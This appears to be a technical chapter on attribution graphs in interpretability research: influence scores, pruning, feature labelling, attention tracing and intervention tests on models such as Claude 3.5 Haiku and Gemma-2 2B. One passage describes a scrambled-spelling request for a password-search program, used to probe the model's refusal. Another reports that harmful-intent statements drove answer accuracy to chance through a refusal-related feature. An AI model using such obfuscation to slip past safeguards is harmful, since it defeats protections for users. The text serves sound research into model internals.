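The token's influence is the sum of its path strengths, about 0.84. The error node has two paths, with strengths of 0.0625 and 0.09375, so its influence is about 0.16. The two influences add up to 1 because everything that reaches the output must start at a token or an error. F1 provides only a quarter of the output's direct input, but its total influence is 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.625. If a graph has several output nodes, Ameisen and colleagues average the influence on them, weighted by each token's probability.

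Taking absolute values discards the difference between positive and negative contributions. Suppose a feature receives inputs of +5, −5 and +1. The first two cancel out, but together they get 91% of the credit. A node with high influence was therefore heavily involved in the computation, but it may have made the answer less likely.

### Measuring how much the features explain

The replacement score is the share of influence that begins at tokens instead of error nodes. In the small graph, it is 0.84.

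The completeness score looks at each node's direct inputs. For each node, one takes the share of input that doesn't come from errors, then averages these shares, weighting each node by its influence on the output. In the small graph, the output and F2 receive nothing directly from the error node, so they both score 1, while F1 scores 0.75. With weights of 1, 0.75 and 0.625, the average is

$$\frac{1 \times 1 + 0.75 \times 1 + 0.625 \times 0.75}{1 + 0.75 + 0.625} \approx 0.93$$

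The completeness score is more lenient than the replacement score. It gives F2 full credit, although half of F2's input comes from F1, which the error node partly drives. It is also unrelated to the completeness of a circuit, which is measured by ablation. Neither graph score uses ablation, so both describe the local replacement model and can't show whether the original model works the same way.

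The difference between the two scores helps explain why Ameisen and colleagues prefer CLTs to per-layer transcoders. On one test prompt, with 10 million features in each dictionary, the replacement score was 0.61 with the CLT and 0.37 with per-layer transcoders, while the completeness scores were nearly the same, at 0.80 and 0.78. Path length probably accounts for much of the gap in replacement score. On another prompt, an analogy about capitals, the average path from a token to the output had 2.3 arrows with the CLT and 3.7 with per-layer transcoders. If errors supply a fifth of the input at every step, a path with two steps keeps 64% of its influence, and one with four steps keeps 41%. The replacement scores could therefore differ widely even if the two kinds of features explained each step equally well.

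These figures come from individual graphs, but averages over a larger set of prompts agree with them. Switching from per-layer transcoders to CLTs improved the scores more than any other change of method, and larger dictionaries brought large but diminishing gains.

Per-layer graphs are longer partly because models write the same information at several layers. In many models, the residual stream vector grows from layer to layer, so after normalisation older information fades unless later layers write it again. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the per-layer graph contains a path of seven steps, all involving Copenhagen features. The CLT replaces them with a few features in layer 1. This makes the graph easier to read and more robust, since losing one link in a long chain would cut off everything before it.

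The per-layer graph also shows Copenhagen features activating a Denmark feature, after which the two kinds of features reinforce each other over several layers. The CLT graph doesn't contain this interaction, although it may well occur in the original model.

### Pruning

An unpruned graph can have millions of arrows even for a short prompt, so Ameisen and colleagues prune it in two stages. They first rank the nodes by their influence on the output and keep just enough of the top nodes to account for 80% of the total influence. They then score each remaining arrow by its normalised weight times the influence of its target, and keep just enough of the top arrows to account for 98% of the total score.

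The same influence is counted again at every node it passes through, so the 80% is not a share of the model's behaviour. In the small graph, the influences of T, F2, F1 and E add up to about 2.4, although there is only 1 unit of output to explain. T, F2 and F1 account for 93% of that total, so a threshold of 95% would keep them and remove the error node. Ameisen and colleagues say they chose their thresholds by hand to balance keeping important paths against keeping the graph readable.

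They tried several node thresholds on another acronym prompt. Pruned nodes count as errors in these scores, so completeness falls as the graph gets smaller:

| Node threshold | Nodes left | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.9 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.8 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.7 | 27 | 0.58 |

The first 27 nodes give a completeness of 0.58, and the last 99 add only 0.04. The default settings leave few enough nodes for a person to inspect individually, but errors or deleted nodes then supply 30% of the weighted input. Pruning with these settings typically removes about 90% of the nodes and 99.8% of the arrows. Many pruned graphs still have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of arrows, more than the graph in the table.

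### Labelling the features

To label a feature, a researcher looks at the texts on which it is active, the tokens it promotes, and the features it is connected to. Features in the early and late layers are the easiest to label. Those in early layers are often input features, which respond to particular words. For example, one feature in the acronym graph is active on "digital" and "digitize" but not on other words. Those in late layers are often output features, which promote a particular token. Ameisen and colleagues label these in the form "say X".

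Labels like "say DAG" can be quite literal. The texts that activate this feature most strongly have little to do with acronyms and include mentions of the museum Mesdag in The Hague and an industrial coating called Aquadag. In both cases the next token is "dag", and promoting that token is enough for the feature's role in the graph.

Features in middle layers take more work to label. One is active at the start of acronyms whose second letter is D, and many of the tokens it promotes also have D as their second letter. Another is active on the first letter of capitalised strings that don't seem to be acronyms, and it suppresses tokens that look like parts of acronyms. The examples that activate it have nothing else obvious in common, so Ameisen and colleagues only tentatively label it as suppressing acronyms. They sometimes started from automatically generated labels but found human labels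 more reliable.

Human labels can be wrong too, and arithmetic is one of the few areas where people can check them thoroughly. Ameisen and colleagues ran Claude 3.5 Haiku on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 to see exactly which of these prompts activate each feature. They found many mistakes in labels based on ordinary text. For example, they had labeled one feature "the sum ends in 5", when it actually meant "one number ends in 6 and the other in 9". Both labels fit 36+59 and imply that the next number ends in 5, but only the first label fits 32+43, whose sum also ends in 5.

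The mistake would change the meaning of the graph, because a feature for "6 and 9" is an intermediate step toward the last digit, while a feature for "ends in 5" already represents that digit. Concepts such as harmful requests have no equivalent of the 10,000 sums, and Ameisen and colleagues expect the labels for those concepts to be worse.

A replication on GPT-2 small found a different kind of mismatch, between the texts that activate a feature and the feature's direct effect on the output. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* used the prompt "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", which the model should complete with a year later than 11. In the texts that activated it most, the feature with the strongest arrow to "18" responded to later years in passages full of dates, and once to a year in Roman numerals, which suggests the label "greater than". But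 when Goodfire varied the starting year and measured the feature's direct contribution to every possible answer, the feature promoted large numbers whatever the starting year was. It would push towards 62 even when the war began in 1790. Goodfire tentatively suggests that the results differ because this test measures the feature by itself, while the texts show how it behaves together with all the others.

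Another feature in the same graph contributed only when the last two digits of the starting year were between 6 and 14, and it promoted only answers from about 10 to 30. A graph for one prompt doesn't show whether a feature is this specialized or more general, because both kinds are active on 1711.

### Supernodes

Many of the features in a graph play nearly the same role. Three features in the acronym graph respond to the word "Digital" in different cases and contexts. Those differences don't matter here because the acronym uses only the initial D. All three features also have positive arrows to the same later features. Ameisen and colleagues combine such nodes into a supernode. They generally want the members of a supernode to promote one another and to affect later nodes in the same direction.

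The weight of an arrow between two supernodes is the average share of input that members of the target group get from the source group. Members that get more of their input from outside the target group count for more. Suppose one member gets all its input from outside, including 0.4 from the source group, and another gets half its input from outside, including 0.1 from the source group. The arrow's weight is then (1 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.1) / 1.5 = 0.3.

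With about a dozen supernodes, the acronym graph becomes readable. Each of the three words activates features that promote its first letter in the right place:

- "Digital" leads to "say D_".
- "Analytics" leads to "say _A".
- "Group" leads to "say _G".

These come together in "say DA_" and "say DAG", which promote the final token. Other features indicate that the text is partway through an acronym and that the acronym starts with N. Each word's features also have direct arrows to "dag" that pass only through attention heads, so the answer doesn't depend entirely on the chain of "say" features. "National" has hardly any influence. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it mainly affects where the model attends, which the graph doesn't show because the attention patterns are frozen.

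How features are grouped depends on the prompt and on the person grouping them. For a prompt about Michael Jordan's sport, Ameisen and colleagues put a feature into the "Michael Jordan" supernode that is more active on the word "synergy" than on the name. This is reasonable because only its response to the name matters on that prompt, but the label no longer describes the feature in general. They also chose not to measure how much of the behaviour their simplified diagrams explain, because the diagrams deliberately leave out necessary but uninteresting nodes. A completeness score of 0.70 for a pruned graph is therefore weak evidence of how much a dozen-box diagram drawn from it explains.

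Researchers have tried to automate the grouping by clustering features with similar decoder vectors or similar arrows. None of these methods could produce all the groups they needed, since features may belong together for different reasons on different prompts. Probe prompting instead groups features by how they behave on a set of short test sentences. A feature that is most active on "Texas" in every sentence that mentions the state goes into a "Texas" group, and one that is most active on whichever word comes just before "Austin" goes into a "say Austin" group. This automates the sorting, but somebody still has to decide which concepts to test, and a feature's behaviour on the test sentences isn't evidence of what it causes.

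Supernodes are necessary partly because of feature splitting, in which a dictionary contains many narrow features instead of the one a person would look for. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, no single "say 'during'" feature covered all twelve test prompts, so a supernode for the word would contain different features on different prompts. This makes it hard to tell whether two graphs show the same mechanism.

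A related problem, feature absorption, leaves gaps in general features. A dictionary may have a feature for US cities that is inactive on New York and Los Angeles, because those cities have features of their own. A graph for a prompt about New York would then have no "US city" node, even if the model uses the general concept. Smaller dictionaries split concepts less, but they also capture less of the computation. For now, people have to group the features of a split concept by hand. Ameisen and colleagues think the solution is a hierarchical dictionary that contains both broad and narrow features.

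### Making graphs with circuit-tracer

The circuit-tracer library automates most of these steps for open models. Given a prompt and a model with a set of trained transcoders, it computes the arrows, prunes the graph and opens it in an interactive viewer. Users can click on a node to see the texts that activate it, write labels and group nodes into supernodes. They can also set features to new values and see how the output changes. The library doesn't train transcoders or interpret the features, and Hanna and colleagues describe labelling and grouping as highly manual.

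By 2026, the transcoders that Hanna and colleagues list for the library covered models from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Most are per-layer, but Gemma-2 2B, Llama 3.2 1B and GPT-OSS 20B also have cross-layer transcoders (CLTs). Transcoders often take up much more space than the model, so the library keeps their decoders on disk and loads them when needed. This lets users trace Gemma-2 2B on a free cloud GPU with about 15 gigabytes of memory. They can also use the library without programming on the website Neuronpedia. In *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers*, Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026) announced graphs for one model that include attention nodes.

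By default, the library explains the probable next tokens, as in the original method. Users can instead choose to explain the difference between two logits. For "The keys on the cabinet", this would trace what makes the logit for "are" higher than the logit for "is", leaving out anything that raises both equally.

Hanna and colleagues used it to reproduce the Dallas graph on Gemma-2 2B with a CLT of 2.5 million features. They found the same "Texas" step between "Dallas" and "Austin" that Anthropic's researchers had seen in other models. The single "Texas" box in their diagram consists of six features that even the CLT had not merged into one, and that read the stream at different layers from 4 to 20.

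### When error nodes take over

In the viewer, each token has a column and each layer has a row. Goodfire's version marks features with circles, errors with diamonds, and tokens and outputs with squares. In a good graph, a reader can follow circles from the output all the way back to the tokens.

Ameisen and colleagues give an example where this fails. Someone asks Claude 3.5 Haiku for a program that searches for passwords, but scrambles the letters and capitals of the request. The model refuses anyway. Its graph contains refusal features just before the answer, but almost all the nodes above the scrambled words are error nodes. Compared with one of the paths in the acronym graph, it looks roughly like this:

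```
"Digital" → Digital features → say "D_" → say "DAG" → "DAG"

            error nodes → refusal features → refusal
```

The graph shows which features produced the refusal but not what activated them. The model may have decoded the word "passwords" or reacted to the strange spelling, and either would produce the same diamonds in the graph.

This is likely because the CLT learned from ordinary text and reconstructs the model's activity poorly on text like this. That seriously limits the use of attribution graphs to study attempts to get around a model's safeguards, because the prompts used in those attempts are often deliberately unusual.

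## Explaining where the model attends

Attribution graphs can also fail on ordinary prompts. Because the attention patterns are frozen, a graph shows what information the heads moved between positions, but not why they moved it from one position rather than another. On some prompts, how the heads select that position is the interesting part of the computation, and Ameisen and colleagues call their graphs essentially useless on those prompts.

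Ameisen and colleagues give the example of the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which Claude 3.5 Haiku continues with "Sally". The graph has a strong arrow from "Sally" features on the earlier name to the output, which shows only that "Sally" occurred earlier. It doesn't show that the model went back to that word because the word followed "Aunt" the first time. Researchers had already explained this kind of repetition, called induction, in models with only two layers, and Ameisen and colleagues admit that their graph could look like a step backwards.

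In another example, the model must choose the year World War II ended from (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. The graph traces the answer "B" to a feature that is active on the tokens after "(B)", but doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct. Ameisen and colleagues found three features that respond to correct answers, and interventions showed that these features matter, but the researchers could only guess how they affected attention.

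### Splitting an attention score into pairs of features

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, fill this gap by going back to how a head chooses where to attend. The head computes a query vector from the residual stream at its own position and a key vector from the stream at each position it could read. The dot product of the two is the attention score:

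$$s = (W_Q\, x_q) \cdot (W_K\, x_k) = x_q^{\top} W_{QK}\, x_k, \qquad W_{QK} = W_Q^{\top} W_K$$

Each stream vector is approximately a sum of SAE features, so one can substitute the sums and multiply out:

$$s = \sum_i \sum_j a_i\, a'_j \left(d_i^{\top} W_{QK}\, d_j\right) + \text{terms that involve a bias or an SAE error}$$

Here $a_i$ is the activation of feature $i$ at the query position, $a'_j$ is the activation of feature $j$ at the key position, and the $d$ vectors are the features' directions. The terms add up exactly to the score.

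Suppose two features are active at the second "Aunt" and two at "Sally":

| Query feature (activation) | Key feature (activation) | Weight of the pair | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Aunt" (2) | Name of an aunt or uncle (3) | 0.5 | 3.0 |
| "Aunt" (2) | First name (1) | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Sadness (1) | Name of an aunt or uncle (3) | 0 | 0 |
| Sadness (1) | First name (1) | −0.1 | −0.1 |

The score is 3.3. Without the aunt-or-uncle feature it would be 0.3, and without the "Aunt" feature it would be −0.1. Removing either feature eliminates the same contribution of 3.0, so the credit belongs to the pair and can't be divided between them.

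The main difficulty is the number of feature pairs. With 100 active features at each position, a single attention score has 10,000 pairs. In a model the size of GPT-2 small, with 144 heads, a 20-token prompt has 210 combinations of query and key positions, which makes about 300 million pairs in total. Nobody can read that many, so researchers need to know which heads and positions matter before looking at the pairs.

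The attention a position gets also depends on the scores of the other positions, because the head uses a function called softmax to convert its scores into weights that add up to 1. A position with a score of 3 gets 88% of the attention if its only competitor has a score of 1, but 50% if the competitor also has a 3. Kamath and colleagues can inspect the scores at every position, but they have no automatic way to find the negative contributions that kept a head from attending elsewhere. *Finding Highly Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) introduces an attribution method that accounts for this competition between positions. It also handles rotary position embeddings, a common design in which the score depends on the positions of the two tokens as well as on what the stream contains.

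### Attaching the pairs to a graph

Connecting these pairs to an attribution graph requires knowing which heads carried the information behind each arrow. This is difficult with transcoder features because two features can be many layers apart. In a model with 12 heads per layer, information that crosses five attention layers can skip each layer or go through any one of its heads, so there are 13⁵, or about 370,000, possible routes. Cross-layer transcoders have the same problem.

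Kamath and colleagues avoid it by placing an SAE on the residual stream at every layer and drawing arrows only between adjacent layers. Each arrow then has a part that passes through the MLP layer, a part that stays in the stream, and a part that passes through a single layer of attention heads. For a source feature s and a target feature t, with directions $v_s$ and $v_t$, head h contributes

$$a_s\, a_t \left(v_t^{\top} O_h V_h\, v_s\right) \cdot \text{attention}_h(p_s, p_t)$$

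to the arrow, where the matrices $V_h$ and $O_h$ determine what the head copies and the last factor is how much it attends from the target's position to the source's. They call this contribution the head loading. A reader can pick an arrow, see which heads have the highest loadings, and open the list of feature pairs behind those heads' scores, with the largest first.

The drawback is that the arrows through MLP layers are no longer linear, and keeping them linear was the reason for using transcoders. Kamath and colleagues also tried two designs that learn features for the attention layers' outputs, but reconstruction errors accumulated from layer to layer until error nodes dominated the graphs.

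With this method, the graph for "Aunt Sally" shows how induction works. At the first "Sally", heads match a "first name" feature in the query with a "title before a name" feature in the key. The "title before a name" feature is active on words such as "Aunt" and "Mr." The heads copy information from "Aunt" to "Sally", which gets a feature for the name of an aunt or uncle. At the second "Aunt", other heads attend to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular.

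Kamath and colleagues tested this by suppressing the aunt-or-uncle feature on "Sally" only in the keys of the relevant heads. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic names for aunts. They had to suppress the feature in roughly 3–10% of all heads, apparently because later heads compensate when earlier ones stop attending. When they froze the other heads' attention patterns, fewer than half as many heads were enough. Their account leaves out the effect of position, so it doesn't explain which name the model would choose if the text mentioned two aunts.

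In the multiple-choice example, the important heads match "correct answer" features in the key with a feature for needing to give a multiple-choice answer. They also favour correct answers whatever the query contains. This explains why the model attends to option B, but not how it recognised 1945 as correct. The "correct answer" features get input from features for 1945 as the end of the war, but error nodes hide most of the input from the question.

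A third case shows that a graph can have the right nodes and still miss the mechanism. Asked whether a banana is yellow, Haiku says yes, and asked whether it is red, it says no. The two answers go through different intermediate features, but these get similar inputs from the word "banana", so the inputs don't explain why the answers differ. The answers differ because one set of attention heads attends to "banana" when the colour fits, and another set when it doesn't. Replacing "yellow" with "red" in the queries of these heads was enough to change the answer from yes to no. The same heads also distinguished 18+5=23 from 18+6=23. Kamath and colleagues found no clear evidence in either case that the model first worked out the right answer and then compared it with the one given.

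### Why harmful intent leads to wrong answers

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) applies the method to a behaviour that matters for safety. Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly answered all 129 questions in a two-option test. When the researchers added a statement that the user intended to do harm with the answer, accuracy fell to 48.1%, about what guessing would achieve. A model that always chose the wrong option to withhold the right one would score close to zero.

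The "correct answer" feature was still more active on the right option in 93% of cases, which suggests that the harmful context usually didn't change which answer the model treated as correct. The heads that normally select the answer were often attending to the wrong option, which suggests that the error often arose there rather than in a later layer that reversed a correct choice.

The researchers traced the interference to one feature in the queries of these heads. They call it "refuse and redirect" because, in ordinary text, it is active where the model detects harm in a request and offers an alternative. Steering against this feature restored accuracy to 93%. Steering against it only in the queries of some middle-layer heads had the same effect, which is good evidence that the feature works through attention rather than by making the model more reluctant in general.

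How the feature favours the wrong option is less certain. It hardly interacts with "correct answer" features but lowers attention to tokens with "harm detection" features, and the weight between the two is 3.4 standard deviations below the average for random pairs. The right answer would therefore get less attention if the model detected more harm there. Increasing harm detection on the wrong answer raised accuracy to 81%, but suppressing it on the right answer did not reliably undo the effect. Anthropic suggests that harm detection may be spread over several features and layers. It also found that SAE errors interact with the refusal feature in ways it can't yet explain.

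The base model, before its training as an assistant, answers every question correctly even with the harmful statements, so the effect appeared with later training, though that training may have reused an existing mechanism. Anthropic presents these results as preliminary, like those a colleague might share at a lab meeting.

### What heads do on other text

The heads in this study do more than select answers, so "answer-selection heads" would be too narrow a name. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that shows what a head does across a broad range of text. For one of these heads, none of the examples that activated it most were multiple-choice questions. The head also helps with tasks such as classifying sentiment and continuing a dialogue, where it finds content that the model has marked as relevant and copies it. Luger and colleagues think this is probably one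 general behaviour, but they don't have a description precise enough to test on new text.

Other heads do several unrelated things. Earlier research identified one head as measuring the width of a line of text, but it also connects the parts of long words, such as "interpret" and "ability", and the parts of years, such as "1" and "776". The name "line-width head" would misdescribe what it does on most prompts about history. Even "connects the parts of years" is too broad, because the head attends strongly only for years from 1000 to 1986.

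An attention head with several behaviours doesn't have to be in superposition with other heads, because it can write each behaviour in a different direction. A polysemantic neuron can add only one direction to the residual stream, so later layers need other neurons to distinguish its meanings.

Looking at which tokens a head attends to can also mislead. Luger and colleagues found a head that attends from a country to cities outside it. In 98% of 185 test sentences that listed four cities from a country and one foreign city, the country's name attended most to the foreign one. But in a text about Zambia, the same head attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to the unrelated word "a", because an earlier head had copied a Zambian feature to the position of "a". When the researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", attention to "a" fell from 0.87 to 0.08. The tokens alone don't reveal this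 cause, so the feature pairs are necessary even for a head whose behaviour seems obvious.

### Replacing attention or making it sparse

If single heads mix behaviours, one could replace them with learned units, as transcoders do for MLP neurons. Anthropic's researchers described an early attempt in the Transformer Circuits Thread as somewhat messy, probably because they had not optimised the training well. In *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) propose another design, Lorsa, which replaces a layer's heads with many more, smaller ones, only a few of which are active on each token. Each small head writes a single direction, like a transcoder feature, while groups of heads share the newly learned weights that determine where they attend. He and colleagues report that Lorsa gives cleaner and more specific versions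 of known behaviours, including induction.

In February 2026, the interpretability team OpenMOSS combined these units with transcoders into what it calls complete replacement models (*Llamascopium*). Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* offers graphs of this kind for Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model. The attention units appear as triangles beside the transcoder features, and clicking a triangle shows which pairs of query and key features contributed most to that unit's attention. Neuronpedia has also redrawn the Dallas graph this way.

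These graphs show attention as nodes, but they depend on two sets of learned approximations, while the original graphs depended on one. Luger and colleagues add that a unit with only one output direction can't represent a general behaviour such as copying any word, so the behaviour gets split across many units. Those attention units would then need to be grouped into supernodes too.

Another approach learns separate features for the heads' queries and keys. *Tracing Feature Circuits* (nuppal, November 2026) describes using transcoders to replace GPT-2's MLP layers, the values that its heads copy, and the queries and keys that determine where the heads attend. In each layer, one transcoder reconstructs the queries of all heads and another reconstructs the keys, each with about 10 to 20 active features per token. A score then has 100 to 400 pairs of features instead of 10,000, but the pairs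 add up to the reconstructed score, which may differ from the model's own. Position may need separate treatment, since an earlier post, *decomposing the qk circuit with bilinear sparse dictionary*, argues that turning positional information into SAE features probably makes it harder to interpret.

Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, change the model instead. They add a gate, either open or closed, to every connection between two tokens and continue training with a penalty on open gates. The penalty grows as long as the model's loss stays below a chosen limit. GPT-2 kept 0.22% of its attention connections, or fewer than ten per head on a 64-token text, and OLMo-7B kept 0.44%. The limits were slightly above the original losses, at 3.50 for GPT-2 (originally 3.48) and 2.29 for OLMo (originally 2.25).

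The circuits for individual tasks needed up to four times fewer heads and up to 100 times fewer connections between components. In graphs made with cross-layer transcoders, fewer heads also carried each arrow, which makes the responsible heads much easier to identify. However, these graphs describe the retrained model. Draye and colleagues encourage it to make the same predictions as the original, but the penalty is meant to change how it reaches them. The method is therefore more useful to developers who can deploy the sparse version than to people who need to explain a model already in use.

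## Testing the graph by intervening on the model

Researchers compute attribution graphs on a local replacement model, so every arrow is a hypothesis about the original model. To test an arrow, they change a feature in the original model and check whether later features and the output respond as the graph predicts. These tests usually suppress or amplify features already in the graph, whereas interchange interventions insert a variable's value from another prompt.

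### Predictions and controls

In the acronym graph, "Digital" and "Analytics" features lead to "say DA_", which promotes "DAG". A careful test of the "Digital" features would go like this:

1. Write down what the graph predicts, including what should stay the same. Suppressing "Digital" should weaken "say D_", "say DA_" and "DAG", but not "say _G", which depends on "Group".
2. Run the original model on the prompt and record the activations.
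3. Run it again with the "Digital" features suppressed, and measure the later features and the output.
4. Repeat the third step with control features, matched in number, layer and strength, that the graph doesn't connect to the answer.

Ameisen and colleagues suppressed each supernode of this graph in turn. Suppressing the supernode for a word weakened the features for that word's initial, and suppressing either "Digital" or "Analytics" weakened "say DA_". This pattern supports the graph better than a drop in the probability of "DAG" alone would, because damage to almost any part of a model can make the right answer less likely.

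Controls show how much a similar but unrelated change would do. Birardi and Paulo (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, used them to test supernodes built from short test sentences. They asked Gemma-2 2B for the capital of the state containing a certain city, suppressed features for that city, state or capital, and amplified the corresponding features for another state. The model then named the other state's capital for 72.8% of 2,450 pairs of states. The rate was 0.7% with random features matched in number and layer, and 4.2% with the features that had the most influence in the graph, whatever their labels. The result therefore depended on the labels, not just on changing many features or influential ones.

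Birardi and Paulo reached 72.8%, however, by taking the best of seven combinations of city, state and capital features for each pair, and trying other strengths if the default failed. The random features got the same search over strengths, but only three attempts per pair. Seven attempts would have raised their success rate to perhaps 1.6%, so the difference in attempts hardly affects the comparison. The labels worked less well on other subjects. When the question was a painter's first name, the swap succeeded for 18.9% of pairs, compared with 1.1% for random features.

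### Constrained and iterative patching

A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) feature writes to many layers, so subtracting its contribution at each one can count the same effect twice. Suppose a feature contributes 1.0 to the MLP output of layer 2 and 0.6 to that of layer 3, and that in the original model layer 3 produces its 0.6 in response to what layer 2 wrote. If we subtract 1.0 at layer 2 and let the model continue, layer 3's output already drops by 0.6. Subtracting the feature's 0.6 there as well would bring the total drop to 1.2.

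Ameisen and colleagues avoid this with constrained patching. They choose a range of layers, take those layers' MLP outputs from an ordinary run, and change each one by exactly the feature's contribution to that layer. They hold the outputs at these values, and the original model computes everything after the range as usual. In the example, patching layers 2 and 3 would lower their outputs by 1.0 and 0.6.

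The drawback is that nothing inside the range can respond to the change. If the change weakens another feature at layer 3, that feature's contribution to layer 3 stays the same. The range also can't extend to the last layer, because the experimenter would then have set every remaining MLP output and the test couldn't show that the graph was wrong.

Iterative patching lets features inside the range react. It recomputes them layer by layer, feeds the changes forward, and puts the resulting residual stream back into the model at the end of the range. This includes more of the feature's effect, but the reactions inside the range come from the replacement model, whose accuracy the test is meant to check. Repeatedly converting activations into features and back also lets errors build up. Ameisen and colleagues therefore prefer constrained patching for testing arrows.

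### Which agreements are informative

Some predictions are almost guaranteed to succeed because the experiment repeats a calculation used to build the graph. Suppose the graph shows that feature A activates B, B activates C, and C promotes the output token. We suppress A with constrained patching, in a range that ends at B's layer, and keep the attention patterns frozen. B becomes weaker, as predicted. We learn little from this result, because the arrow from A to B was calculated from how much A's decoder vectors add to B's input through the same frozen attention.

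The effects on C and the output are informative because they depend on how the original model's later MLP layers respond to the change. If B falls and C doesn't, either the graph is wrong about the step from B to C or something else in the model has compensated. A report that "all downstream features responded as expected" is therefore weak evidence for the graph unless it distinguishes features like B from features like C.

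Freezing attention also removes one way the prediction could fail. In the original model, suppressing A might make an attention head attend to a different word, which could cancel or enlarge the effect. Birardi and Paulo did not freeze attention, so their swaps had to work even if attention changed.

### Choosing the strength and the layers

One might expect researchers to suppress a feature by setting it to zero. Ameisen and colleagues often had to use a negative multiple of its original value to change the output noticeably. If a feature has activation $a$ and we multiply it by $M$, the change is

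$$\Delta a = (M - 1)\,a$$

If a feature's activation is 2, multiplying it by 0 lowers it by 2, multiplying it by −1 lowers it by 4, and multiplying it by −5 lowers it by 12. In the acronym graph, suppressing "say _A" had only a minor effect on the output at a factor of −1 but a clear effect at −5. This supernode contains a single feature, which affects the output mainly through "say DA_".

Ameisen and colleagues suspect that strong factors are necessary because an intervention captures only part of a mechanism, even when the graph describes the mechanism correctly. For example, other features may carry the same information, and constrained patching leaves out effects within its range. Pushing a feature below zero can compensate, but it puts the model in an artificial state because a CLT feature is never negative in normal operation. An effect at −5 shows that the feature's direction can change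 the answer, but setting the feature to zero better measures how much it contributed on that prompt. The same caution applies to experiments that insert an absent feature, where the researchers often used activations well above the feature's usual level.

The choice of layers can also exaggerate the measured effect. For each supernode in the acronym graph, Ameisen and colleagues tried several end points for the layer range and reported the one that suppressed the output most. If an intervention had no systematic effect, the average of ten independent measurements would be close to zero, but the largest would typically be about 1.5 standard deviations above it. Overlapping ranges don't give independent measurements, so the exaggeration is probably smaller here, but it is in the same direction. Researchers can correct for it by running the same search on control features or by choosing the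 range on other prompts.

Plotting the effect for every end point is more informative than reporting the maximum. The "Analytics" features act on "DAG" mainly through "say" features in layer 13 and later. Ameisen and colleagues therefore expected the effect of suppressing "Analytics" to level off before layer 13, then shrink as the range grew to cover the "say" features and kept them from reacting. A curve that fell much earlier or later would be evidence against the graph.

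### How well influence predicts ablation

Tests of a few chosen supernodes can't show how often a graph's predictions hold. Ameisen and colleagues ablated every feature in the graphs for 20 prompts and compared each ablation's effect on the output with the feature's influence, which adds up the strengths of all its paths to the output. Influence predicted these effects better than the feature's direct arrow to the output did, and the direct arrow predicted them better than the feature's activation did. The indirect paths therefore contain information about the original model.

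Across pairs of features, influence and the effect of ablation had a Spearman correlation of 0.72. A Spearman correlation compares two rankings, and is 1 when the orders are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. The researchers applied every intervention to the feature's own layer and the next two, rather than choosing the best range for each feature.

Still, 0.72 is weaker evidence than it looks. Some of the affected features lie inside the three-layer range, where direct effects are nearly guaranteed. Influence also ignores signs, so Ameisen and colleagues compared it with the absolute size of each effect. A feature that suppressed another would count as a success even if the graph showed it as an activator.

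*Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) describes a different kind of graph, made for conversations, in which each arrow summarises the effect of a whole turn. A total of 36,000 interventions, across 300 conversations and three types of SAE, tested the signs of the 40 strongest arrows between layers in each graph. The signs were right in nearly all cases, and in at least 95% of cases for every graph. This is reassuring about strong arrows, but weak arrows are the most likely to have the wrong sign.

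### How quickly the two models diverge

Ameisen and colleagues also made the same changes in the local replacement model and in the original model, with attention frozen in both, and compared how the activations shifted in later layers. One layer after the change, the two shifts had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4.

A cosine of 0.8 means that the shifts point in directions about 37 degrees apart. If they had the same length, the squared error relative to that length would be

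$$2 - 2 \times 0.8 = 0.4$$

The two results are therefore consistent if the replacement model gets the size of the shift about right but the direction somewhat wrong. Predicting no shift would give an error of 1.

The discrepancies grow from layer to layer, gradually in direction, but the errors in size can become very large. Larger dictionaries reconstruct the model's ordinary activations better, but their directions were no more faithful after a change, and the largest showed signs of being slightly worse. Their errors in size also grew more than those of smaller dictionaries. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the frozen normalisation is the cause, because the original model rescales the residual stream after every change.

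Per-layer transcoders gave broadly similar directions. They had a lower squared error than CLTs one layer after the change. But in the largest dictionaries, their errors then built up slightly faster, perhaps because their paths have more steps.

These results suggest trusting a graph's predictions only across a few layers at a time. If an explanation runs from layer 2 to layer 15, suppressing its first feature and seeing the answer change doesn't test most of the steps in between, so it is better to intervene on several intermediate features as well.

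### The same test on image generators

In *DifFRACT*, Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026) built attribution graphs for FLUX.1[schnell], which turns random noise into a picture in four steps. Its early layers process the text prompt and the picture in separate streams, connected by attention. The researchers trained a transcoder for each stream in 16 of these layers. Each graph explains one feature at one step.

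To test 86 graphs, they took the 30 most influential features in each, ablated them one at a time in the original model, and measured the effect on the other 29. This gives 870 pairs per graph. The Spearman correlation between these effects and influence averaged 0.68 for graphs that explain a picture feature and 0.55 for those that explain a text feature.

The 0.68 is close to the 0.72 for language models, and the test was harder in one way, because Mazur and colleagues removed a feature's contribution and let everything afterwards react, including attention. They could do this because a per-layer transcoder feature writes to only one layer. The strongest influences were the easiest to predict. Among weaker ones, pairs with the same predicted influence could have effects that differed by a factor of ten or more. The 86 graphs aren't a random sample, because they came from the researchers'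 own case studies, for which they had kept graphs that suggested a testable idea. On two other image generators, FLUX.1[dev] and SD3.5-medium, the averages were 0.62 and 0.58.

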